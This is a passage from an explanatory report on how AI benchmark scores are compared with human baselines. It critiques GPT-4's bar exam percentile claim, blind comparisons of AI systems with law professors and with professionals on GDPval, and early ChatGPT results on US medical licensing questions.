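| Mean | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The agent beat both people only on slides. Its averages come from three successful builds per task and exclude any that failed completely. If one build in four had failed and counted as zero, its averages would be a quarter lower.

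Since both sides had the same model, the comparison mostly measures what a person adds to it. For example, people asked better questions. The simulated business user disclosed details only when asked, and people obtained 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 on its own. Across all the models tested, builds tended to score higher when more requirements had been obtained, although the correlation was modest.

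These scores can't show how Opus 4.8 ranks among people who build such systems without AI. Researchers could measure that by banning assistants, but many engineers use them every day, and some might do worse without them now than they would have before they came to rely on them. If researchers allow assistants, the human baseline rises with each new model, so a score of 0.66 for "a person" is hard to interpret unless the report also names the model that person used.

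## GPT-4 and the bar exam: one score, several percentiles

The American bar exam provides a much larger human baseline than engineering studies with two participants per task. Tens of thousands of people sit it every year, without books and under uniform rules. OpenAI used this exam for one of the best-known human-percentile claims in AI when it released its language model GPT-4 in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* put the model's score on a simulated bar exam, 298 out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers". That score is higher than those of about 90%, 68%, 62% or 45% of people, depending on who is in the comparison.

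### The exam and the score

Most US jurisdictions require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts:

- The Multistate Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and is worth 200 points.
- The Multistate Essay Exam has six essay questions and is worth 120 points.
- The Multistate Performance Test has two practical writing tasks, such as drafting a memo from supplied documents, and is worth 80 points.

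Multiple choice and writing each make up half of the exam's 400 points. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, most commonly 270.

Two legal scholars and two people from Casetext, a legal AI company, ran the test for OpenAI. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 297 points, with 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance test. OpenAI reports a total of 298. OpenAI checked the questions against GPT-4's training data and found none of them there.

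GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 68% for people. It scored 88% on contracts, where people average 70%. On torts it scored 65%, against an average of 71%, so a test of torts alone would have put it below the average candidate.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. *UBE Percentiles*, a guide for candidates from the tutoring company JD Advising, recommends a chart from Illinois as an unofficial substitute. Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019.

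In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that a chart from a recent exam put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies the benchmark as the Illinois exam of February 2019. On that chart, 290 points is at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th.

Katz's university soon publicized the footnote's claim in a press release. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) announced that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, good enough for the 90th percentile. But the 75% was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half, while the percentile came from its score on the whole exam.

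The bar exam takes place every February and July. Most candidates first take it in July, and those who fail can try again in February. Reshetar (2022), the National Conference's research director, gives figures for 2019. In February, about 62% of candidates nationwide had failed before and 22% were first-timers. In July, about 23% had failed before and 65% were first-timers. The rest had no recorded status. The average multiple-choice score was 134.0 in February and 141.1 in July.

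Repeaters made up 71% of bar exam candidates in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). Illinois had the same share in February 2025, with 535 repeaters and 219 first-timers, according to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026). Of those repeaters, 36% passed, compared with 84% of the 1,861 first-timers who took the Illinois exam that July.

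The percentiles differ between February and July because the candidates differ. Examiners repeat some multiple-choice questions from earlier exams and use the answers to put all scores on one scale, so 298 points should reflect the same performance in either month. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, 290 points is at the 59th percentile and 300 at the 70th, which puts GPT-4's 298 at the 68th.

Combining the two groups, weighted by how many people took each Illinois exam in 2025, puts GPT-4 at about the 73rd percentile. That still overstates GPT-4's standing, because anyone who failed in July and retook the exam in February is counted twice.

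OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative because it reported the lower end of the percentile range for each score. This choice only affects how people with the same score are ranked. On the Advanced Placement biology exam, for example, 15% of students get the top mark of 5, so OpenAI placed GPT-4's 5 at the 85th percentile. Reporting the lower end does not correct for a bar exam percentile chart that includes many people who had already failed the exam.

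### Martínez's recalculation

In 2023, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, traced the percentile to the February chart and tried to calculate a better one. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) estimates GPT-4's rank among all first-time candidates and among those who passed. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so he assumed it was normal and worked out its mean and standard deviation from official statistics.

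First-time test takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half in 2019. Examiners scale the written half to have roughly the same average and spread, so Martínez used 143.8 as the average for that half too, which gives an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

He inferred the standard deviation from the pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean and z the point on the standard normal curve below which the failing share falls, then

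σ = (x − μ) / z.

Martínez used New York's figures. The state's pass mark of 266 is 21.6 points below the mean. A failure rate of 27% would put that mark at z = −0.61, giving a standard deviation of −21.6/−0.61, or about 35. His published percentiles also imply a standard deviation of about 35.

Among first-time test takers, GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile if scores are normally distributed.

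To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. That score is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, so out of 100 first-timers, 31 score below it and 69 pass. About 62 of the 100 score below GPT-4, including the 31 who failed. GPT-4 beats the other 31, who make up 45% of the 69 who passed.

Martínez did the same for each half of the exam, using 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the written part. The table gives all his estimates.

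| Population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the comparison with people who passed. The higher figure probably comes from rounding GPT-4's score up to 300, which a separate table in the paper puts at the 48th percentile. The calculation above supports the 45th. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* (2024) reported the 48th and 15th percentiles as ranks among first-timers, but the correct ranks for that group are the 62nd and 42nd.

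Changing the assumptions shifts these percentiles, but not enough to support the original claim. The mean of 143.8 includes first-timers from both months. Using the July first-timers' mean of 145.1 instead lowers GPT-4's rank to the 59th percentile among first-timers and the 43rd among those who passed. If New York's first-time pass rate were 80%, the standard deviation would be about 26, and the ranks would rise to the 66th and 54th percentiles.

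### Which people to count

OpenAI's phrase "top 10% of test takers" was literally true of February candidates, but few readers would guess that most of them had already failed the exam. Readers probably imagine a typical class of law graduates, and first-timers are the closest match. Counting only first-timers also avoids counting anyone twice.

In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez recommends using people who passed as the comparison group for any claim about actual lawyers. That is reasonable, but removing everyone who failed changes what a percentile means. A candidate with exactly 270 points has just qualified as a lawyer, yet is at the 31st percentile among first-timers and at zero among those who passed. Someone who ranks low in the second group can therefore still be competent to practise.

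Martínez's group also leaves out people who qualified at a later attempt. Repeaters made up about 17% of everyone who passed in 2025, based on the pass rates in The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026). GPT-4's true percentile among all new lawyers is somewhere between the 45th and the 54th, which it would reach if it outscored every repeater who passed.

Martínez got the 15th percentile for the written half by removing everyone who scored below 135 on it, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them passed, because a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to balance out. They don't, because the cut on each half removes low scorers who passed the exam. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed value), GPT-4's written score is still poor, at about the 20th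 percentile among first-timers who passed.

Human scores may also understate what people can do, because candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark. Martínez compares them to recruits who need to run a seven-minute mile and don't train to run any faster. GPT-4's rank above the pass mark is therefore partly a comparison with people who had stopped trying to improve. Martínez also objects that a model trained on so much legal text is effectively taking an open-book exam, but this objection is weaker because candidates also spend months memorising the law.

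### How the essays got their marks

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being accurate. The multiple-choice part of that score is reliable. Martínez repeated the test 50 times with two prompts and five settings for the randomness of the model's answers. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly what Katz and colleagues had found, and neither the prompt nor the randomness setting made a significant difference.

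GPT-4's score on the written half is much less certain. Official graders are trained and work from detailed guidelines and a list of the points each answer should cover. Before marking real papers, they blindly grade 30 practice essays to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues had a law professor and a practising attorney, who both co-wrote the paper, agree on marks. The paper reports no rubric or training in bar grading. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates, but nobody knows what marks those answers had received.

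The two graders knew that they were marking a model's work. Outside lawyers reviewed selected samples blind and gave the same or higher marks. That makes deliberate generosity unlikely, but it doesn't show what a trained bar grader would have given.

GPT-4 also answered the essay questions under different conditions from human candidates. Candidates read a whole question with its subquestions, but Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded, after finding in early trials that this produced more detailed answers.

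The conversion from marks to points is an even larger problem. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on each written part, and the paper's 84 and 56 points are 4.2/6 of the maximum for each part. On the real exam, Reshetar explains, essay marks are relative, so the best answers in the group get a 6, the next best a 5, and so on. Examiners then rescale the marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores in that jurisdiction.

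In an invented jurisdiction, multiple-choice scores average 141 with a standard deviation of 17, and essay marks have a standard deviation of 1. If the average essay mark is 3.5, a 4.2 converts to 141 + 0.7 × 17, or about 153 points. If the average is 4.5, it converts to about 136. Added to GPT-4's 158 multiple-choice points, the first result would put it at the 75th percentile among first-timers and the second at the 57th. Katz and colleagues did not have the other candidates' marks, so their 140 points could be too low or too high. In the notation used earlier, s and F come from different grading.

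GPT-4's results on other exams are some reason to suspect that its writing score on the bar exam was too high. OpenAI placed it at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admission test, and between the 14th and 44th on an Advanced Placement exam in English language. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on either test. With nine fewer points for writing on the bar exam, its rank among first-timers would have fallen to the 24th percentile on the written half and the 52nd overall.

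The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored 157 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 113 from the written half to reach 270. By the paper's conversion, 113 points is an average mark of 3.4. For GPT-4 to have really fallen short, the two graders would have had to be too generous by an average of 0.8 of a mark per answer. Katz and colleagues also published all of GPT-4's written answers, so readers can check the marks themselves.

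### What a better prompt adds

The two prompts in the original test were similar, so Martínez also tried a wider range of prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% when given the best settings from his replication and several sample questions with explained answers.

| | Plain instruction | Tailored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.9% | 79.5% |
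| Scaled score out of 200 | about 150 | about 164 |
| Percentile, July candidates | 70th | 95th |
| Percentile, first-timers | 64th | 87th |
| Percentile, those who passed | 48th | 82nd |

The prompt can therefore shift GPT-4's multiple-choice rank about as much as the choice of population does. If its written score stayed at 140, GPT-4 would rank at the 53rd percentile of first-timers on the whole exam with the plain instruction and at the 68th with the tailored one.

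The tailored prompt may well be the fairer test, because candidates know they are sitting the bar exam and most have paid for a course full of sample questions. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 doesn't come close to the top 10% of first-time test-takers on the whole exam.

### The reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile despite the criticism. They considered it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, who had probably learned more at law school than later ones.

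Neither reason addresses the repeaters. The point about the pandemic has some support because the average multiple-choice score in February fell from 134.0 in 2019 to 131.2 in 2026, though a larger share of repeaters could explain much of that drop. If first-timers' scores fell just as far, by about six points on the whole exam, GPT-4 would be at the 68th percentile among them.

Katz and Bommarito's claims about their own paper were better supported. Their draft focused on the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. The final version focuses on the pass marks, which GPT-4 cleared everywhere. OpenAI put "top 10%" in the abstract of its own report. When Live Science asked OpenAI about Martínez's findings, a spokesperson pointed to a line in the report's appendix that names the outside groups that ran the exam.

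Martínez still calls GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive. OpenAI placed GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th percentile, but even the February chart puts it near the 2nd. By his estimates, the percentile among first-time test takers rose from the 2nd with GPT-3.5 to the 62nd with GPT-4.

### Bar exams since GPT-4

GPT-4's result is more than three years old, and newer models do far better on legal exams. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 scored 163, around the 88th percentile. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a model that answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Ku tested eight models that reason at length before answering and found that changing the prompt had no meaningful effect, so the gap between Martínez's two prompts may have been a problem limited to models of GPT-4's generation.

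*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reported the first language-model system to pass the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam with the original questions and official scoring. Earlier systems had answered versions that split each question into simpler true-or-false statements.

A single run on this exam can give a misleading score. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes an open model for Japanese law, gives the average 2026 score as 118.1 out of 175 for all candidates and 126.2 for those who passed. When its developers ran the same system four times with different random seeds, its scores on one exam paper were 10 to 16 points apart. Random variation alone could therefore make a system look like an average candidate on one run and better than the average successful candidate on the next.

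Models have done worse on written answers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave the models' essays an average of 25.6 out of 100 and rated none excellent. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o3, all much less capable than current models.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found the same split in India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four exams with objective questions. On three written papers from an exam for advocates, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total. Their margins ranged from 9 points to 50, so a study with only one of these graders could have reported either a near tie or a large human lead.

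Developers now also test legal models on longer assignments. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 86.9% on a benchmark of legal agent work and GPT-5.4 scores 76.1%, but their table ranks models only against one another.

The exam that GPT-4 took is being phased out. Ten jurisdictions were due to switch in July 2026 to a successor that puts more weight on lawyering skills and less on memorisation, and ABA Journal reports that the current version ends in February 2028. The Illinois charts were already a stand-in for the Uniform Bar Exam, and they can't give a percentile for its replacement.

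## Blind comparisons with professionals on chosen tasks: law professors and office work

Experts in a blind comparison, unlike the graders of GPT-4's bar exam essays, see a model's work beside a person's work on the same task and don't know which is which. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins.

Hiding the author matters because lawyers judge a text partly by who they think wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human work as more correct than documents labelled as AI-generated. Comparing pairs also seems to suit legal writing better than scoring each answer against a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, includes an experiment in which attorneys assessed AI answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' judgements correlated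 with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used a rubric.

### Sixteen professors and forty questions

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professors of contract law in blind tests. The Stanford team invited all 60 professors who had taught from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 took part. Of those 16, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked US law schools, compared with 22% of the 60 invited.

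Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class. The research team chose 40 of them, ten each on cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. One hypothetical asks whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. The team chose the questions before the professors and the AI systems wrote their answers, so the results did not affect the selection.

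Each professor answered ten questions submitted by colleagues, for a total of 153 answers. They were instructed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Their answers were compared with those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. Both were among the leading systems in August 2025, when the professors judged the answers.

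Salinas and colleagues told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 if the question needed it. The 50–108 range covered the middle half, by length, of the sample answers professors submitted with their questions, so about a quarter of those samples were shorter than the AI's minimum. This may have helped the AI, because longer answers won more often, and length was the strongest predictor of winning among the seven style features the team measured. But those features together explained only part of the AI's lead.

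The same 16 professors then judged pairs of answers that never included their own. They chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student and could not declare a tie. In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers.

Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and the one who liked them least chose them 56% of the time. On average, judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. One professor's answers were flagged almost 40% of the time, but the human average would still be about 10% without that professor.

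The title of Stanford Law School's announcement, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, leaves out the three-minute limit. The limit is fair for a claim about office hours, where a professor has to answer on the spot. With an hour and a library, the professors would surely have written better answers. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* points out that even in office hours a professor can ask a follow-up question or work out why a student is confused. The study did not test these abilities or measure whether students learn more from the AI's answers.

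The study also provides less evidence about open questions than its framing suggests. Salinas and colleagues present it as a test of fields where no single answer is correct, but the professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer and only ten as lacking one because the law is vague or unsettled.

### Why 2,918 judgements count for less

The professors made 2,918 judgements, an average of 73 per question. A few of these compared the two AI systems with each other. Judgements on the same question tend to go the same way. For example, an AI system that misunderstands a question about revoking an offer will probably lose most of its comparisons on that question.

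A standard formula estimates how many independent judgements would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judgements, m is the number per question and ρ is the correlation between two judgements on the same question. The study's agreement figures suggest a plausible value for ρ. Professors who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 69% of the time, averaging over the four types of question. If they had voted independently, each with a 75% chance of choosing the AI, they would have agreed 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.17 for judgements of the same pair. It should be lower for judgements of different pairs on the same question, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess.

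If the correlation between judgements on the same question is ρ = 0.1, the 2,918 judgements carry as much information as about 356 independent ones (2,918/8.2). The margin of error on a 75% win rate then grows from 1.6 percentage points to 4.5. If all judgements on a question agreed, there would be only 40 independent results and the margin would be about 13 points. Even then, the low end of the range would be about 62%, so the finding that professors preferred the AI is secure, though the exact size of that preference is uncertain.

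Salinas and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for win rates as if every judgement were independent. Their analysis of writing style accounts for repeated judges and repeated pairs of answers, and they resampled whole answers for the harm rates, but neither method accounts for answers that share a question.

The choice of professors also adds uncertainty. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI systems. Replacing the weakest professor with one as good as the best would have lowered the AI's win rate by about three percentage points, nearly twice the margin of error calculated by treating the judgements as independent.

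Salinas and colleagues also take the agreement among judges as evidence of a shared professional standard, but they compare it with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how often each AI answer won. Compared with the 62.5% expected from independent votes, agreement was clearly higher on policy questions (77%) but barely higher on doctrine and hypotheticals (about 65%).

To rank newer models, the team used another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. It agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. In 42,652 further comparisons, it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the professors. All the comparisons used the same 40 questions, so they provide little evidence of how the systems would do on other questions.

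### A 76% win rate and a 94th percentile

Win rates can differ widely from the percentile ranks they resemble. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons and came out ahead of 15 of the 16 professors overall, so its strict percentile rank within this group is 15/16, or 94%. The two figures differ because a professor who wins 40% of the comparisons with Gemini still ranks below it.

A win rate can also overstate a system's rank. An AI system that wins 45% of its comparisons with each of 100 lawyers ranks last, because it loses to every one of them more often than it wins. To turn comparisons into a percentile, researchers need enough work from each professional to tell which of them the system beats overall. The Stanford study has about ten answers per professor, which is enough for a rough ranking of these 16 volunteers but not for a rank among law professors in general.

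### Legal software against lawyers, one task at a time

The Vals Legal AI Report, which the AI evaluation company Vals AI published in February 2025, gave the lawyers and the AI tools separate scores on each task instead of a win rate. It covered tools from four vendors and seven tasks based on work from large US law firms, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The tasks included summarising documents, marking up drafts and answering questions about a document. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services provider, and that Vals AI's automated system graded the work blind.

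AI outperformed the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). One of the other three was research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, which requires several rounds of searching. The lawyers scored 70.1% on this task, while Oliver, the only AI tool entered, scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

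Separate scores are more useful to a law firm than a single figure because the firm can look up the kind of work it needs. The scores do not show where a tool would rank among lawyers, since the human baseline is one score per task. Lawyers from a services provider may also differ from those at the large firms that supplied the tasks.

The choice of tools may have affected the results too. LexisNexis took part in the tests but, after the report was written, withdrew from every task except legal research. The company told Artificial Lawyer that the timing hadn't worked. Whatever the reason, late withdrawals can bias the published results, as quiet withdrawals could at the Mathematical Olympiad.

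The legal research study, described in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, came out that October and used 200 questions about US law. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another, and Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy. The lawyers did their research without AI.

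### GDPval: office work from 44 occupations

OpenAI applied blind comparison to a much wider range of work with GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. To choose the tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector they took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital according to GPT-4o. This left 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and estate agents.

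Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks per occupation based on their own work, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks, and those it accepted averaged 14 years' experience. They are probably better than typical members of their professions, which makes it harder for the AI to win.

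GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The AI gets all its instructions at the start and can't ask questions. Long projects are rare. In the 220 tasks that OpenAI published and used for its human grading, the median task takes a professional five hours and the longest takes 100. AI win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

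For the original results, each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with a professional's work. This gave nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. If ρ is again 0.1, these are equivalent to about 1,100 independent judgements, three times the equivalent number for the Stanford study's 2,918 comparisons. The graders also took much more care, spending over an hour per comparison on average.

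The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but left their style and content unchanged, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Experts also disagreed fairly often. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

### Wins, ties and the 50% line

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described this as how often the AI "did better than an industry expert", which wrongly counts ties as wins. In OpenAI's paper, Patwardhan and colleagues first reported that the model matched or beat experts in just over half of the tasks, then corrected this to "just under half" in a later version.

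The combined figure counts every tie in the AI's favour, so a score of 50% is still short of parity. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham gave wins and ties separately for two versions of GPT-5.2. The table adds the human wins calculated from those figures and a score that counts each tie as half a win.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning |
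|---|---|---|
| AI wins | 60% | 50% |
| Ties | 14% | 21% |
| Human wins | 26% | 29% |
| AI wins plus half of ties | 67% | 60.5% |
| AI wins plus all ties | 74% | 71% |

The Pro version leads by ten points if only wins count and by three if ties count in full. Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together because the professional's work on some tasks may be hard to improve on. That is a good reason to report ties, but readers still need to see wins and ties separately.

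OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives combined win and tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), and OpenAI has since released stronger models. If GPT-5.5 tied about as often as the two GPT-5.2 versions did, it won between 64% and 71% of its comparisons outright, so experts now usually prefer the AI's work on these tasks.

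### From a finished product to a job

GPT-5.5's 84.9% doesn't place it at the 85th percentile of professionals. Each GDPval comparison uses one professional's work on one task, and no professional did all 220 tasks, so there is no distribution of human scores in which to rank the model. A model could reach a 50% win rate by performing like an average expert on every task, or by beating every expert on half of the tasks and losing on the rest.

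The ranking of models also depends on the mix of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) breaks down the launch results by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 had win rates of 45–48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. On a test with only plain-text tasks, GPT-5 would have ranked ahead of Claude.

A win rate supports the claim that experts often like an AI's finished work at least as much as an experienced professional's when the AI has complete instructions for a self-contained task. But a professional's job also includes finding out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

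A win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one equally as losses, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic if used in real life. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, and the paper gives a figure of 90 times for GPT-5. These speeds leave out the time spent checking the work. If an expert spends an average of 109 minutes checking GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. That figure uses GPT-5's win rate of 39%, and the saving would be larger with newer models.

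Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high on such benchmarks, professionals would delegate tasks to it and check the results, and it would not take over whole jobs. They also describe the Remote Labor Index, which compares AI output with 240 real freelance projects, mostly in design, video and other visual work, that took people 29 hours on average. In February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%, the best AI system on the Remote Labor Index matched or beat the freelancer's work on 4% of projects. Part of that gap may exist because the test software lacked the right design tools, but the choice of tasks surely explains much of it.

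## Medical licensing questions with the images removed

The choice of questions also shaped the first reports that AI could pass the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT could read only text in early 2023, so researchers removed questions with images before testing it, much as AlphaGeometry's evaluation left out Olympiad problems that its language couldn't express. The best figures in one widely cited result also left out questions to which ChatGPT gave no clear answer, a filter that is harder to notice.

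### What a pass means

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts. Medical students typically take Step 1, which covers the sciences behind medicine, after two years of study, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) in their fourth year. Doctors usually take Step 3 after six months to a year of postgraduate training, and it includes computer simulations of patients as well as multiple-choice questions.

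Step 2 CK and Step 3 are scored from 1 to 300, while Step 1 has been pass/fail since 2022. As on the bar exam, examiners adjust scores for small differences in difficulty between versions. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* page, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass, but the share varies by Step and by version. If, hypothetically, a hard version required 57% and an easier one 63%, an AI system that scored 61% on an unadjusted set of questions could pass or fail depending on how hard the questions were.

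According to USMLE, the current pass marks are 218 for Step 2 CK and 200 for Step 3. Each is at about the 3rd percentile of first-time candidates from accredited US and Canadian medical schools (USMLE, 2024). On the bar exam, by comparison, Martínez estimates that the usual pass mark is at the 31st percentile of first-timers.

### ChatGPT's unclear answers

For *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) started with 376 sample questions from the exam's website and removed those with images or graphs. They report keeping 350, but their counts for the three Steps add up to 343, which would mean they removed 33. In their preprint, they had kept only 305.

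Two physicians then graded each response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. The paper gives every score twice, with the indeterminate answers excluded and with them included in the total. Working back from those percentages gives approximate numbers of questions for the ordinary multiple-choice format:

| | Questions | Correct | Indeterminate | Score if excluded | Score if counted as wrong |
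|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 119 | 43 | 42 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
| Step 2 CK | 102 | 58 | 4 | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Step 3 | 122 | 68 | 11 | 61.3% | 55.7% |
| Total | 343 | 169 | 57 | 59.1% | 49.3% |

Excluding the 57 unclear answers raises the overall score by ten percentage points, to just under the approximate pass mark. The Step 1 score rises by almost 20 points. This filter is much like selecting questions by result, because the model's responses determine which questions count.

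The real exam has no category for unclear answers. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (2023), Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, who work for the exam's co-sponsor, the National Board of Medical Examiners, point out that unanswered questions are marked wrong, and that ChatGPT scored below 60% on all three Steps under this rule. Counting every unclear answer as wrong may be slightly harsh, since a person who can't decide will usually guess. With five options per question, random guesses on the 57 unclear answers would add about 11 correct answers and bring the overall score to 52.6%. If the 33 dropped questions were also counted as wrong, and no guesses were added, the score would be 45%.

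The preprint described ChatGPT as "comfortably within the passing range", but the published version said ChatGPT "now approaches" that range. By then, MedPage Today had run the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam".

Another team's paper, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, used questions from the same public source. It reports 64.4% on 87 Step 1 questions, well above either of Kung's Step 1 figures, and 57.8% on 102 Step 2 questions. Because the samples are so small and there is no agreed rule for unclear answers, the published scores could support either a pass or a fail.

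### Putting the image questions back

Yaneva and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 377 sample questions, including 52 with images or other non-text material, for which it received only the text. The researchers asked every question three times and accepted an answer only if it named the correct option and no other. The table shows averages across the three rounds.

| | Text-only questions | Questions missing an image | All questions |
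|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 68.1% of 93 | 45.7% of 27 | 63.1% of 120 |
| Step 2 CK | 70.1% of 108 | 69.4% of 12 | 70.0% of 120 |
| Step 3 | 61.8% of 124 | 46.2% of 13 | 60.3% of 137 |

Removing the image questions raises the Step 1 score by five points and the combined score by about two. That is a smaller effect than Kung's exclusion of unclear answers, but it matters for a model this close to the pass mark. Removing them also leaves a smaller share of questions on radiology, dermatology and cardiology, which rely more on images than other fields do.

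ChatGPT still got about half of the image questions right without seeing the images, far more than guessing would give. Some of these questions may not need their image. In other cases ChatGPT described graphs it had made up, and it may have drawn on similar descriptions in its training data. Yaneva and colleagues suggest testing whether people could also answer these questions without the images. Until someone does, nobody knows how much the missing images lowered ChatGPT's score.

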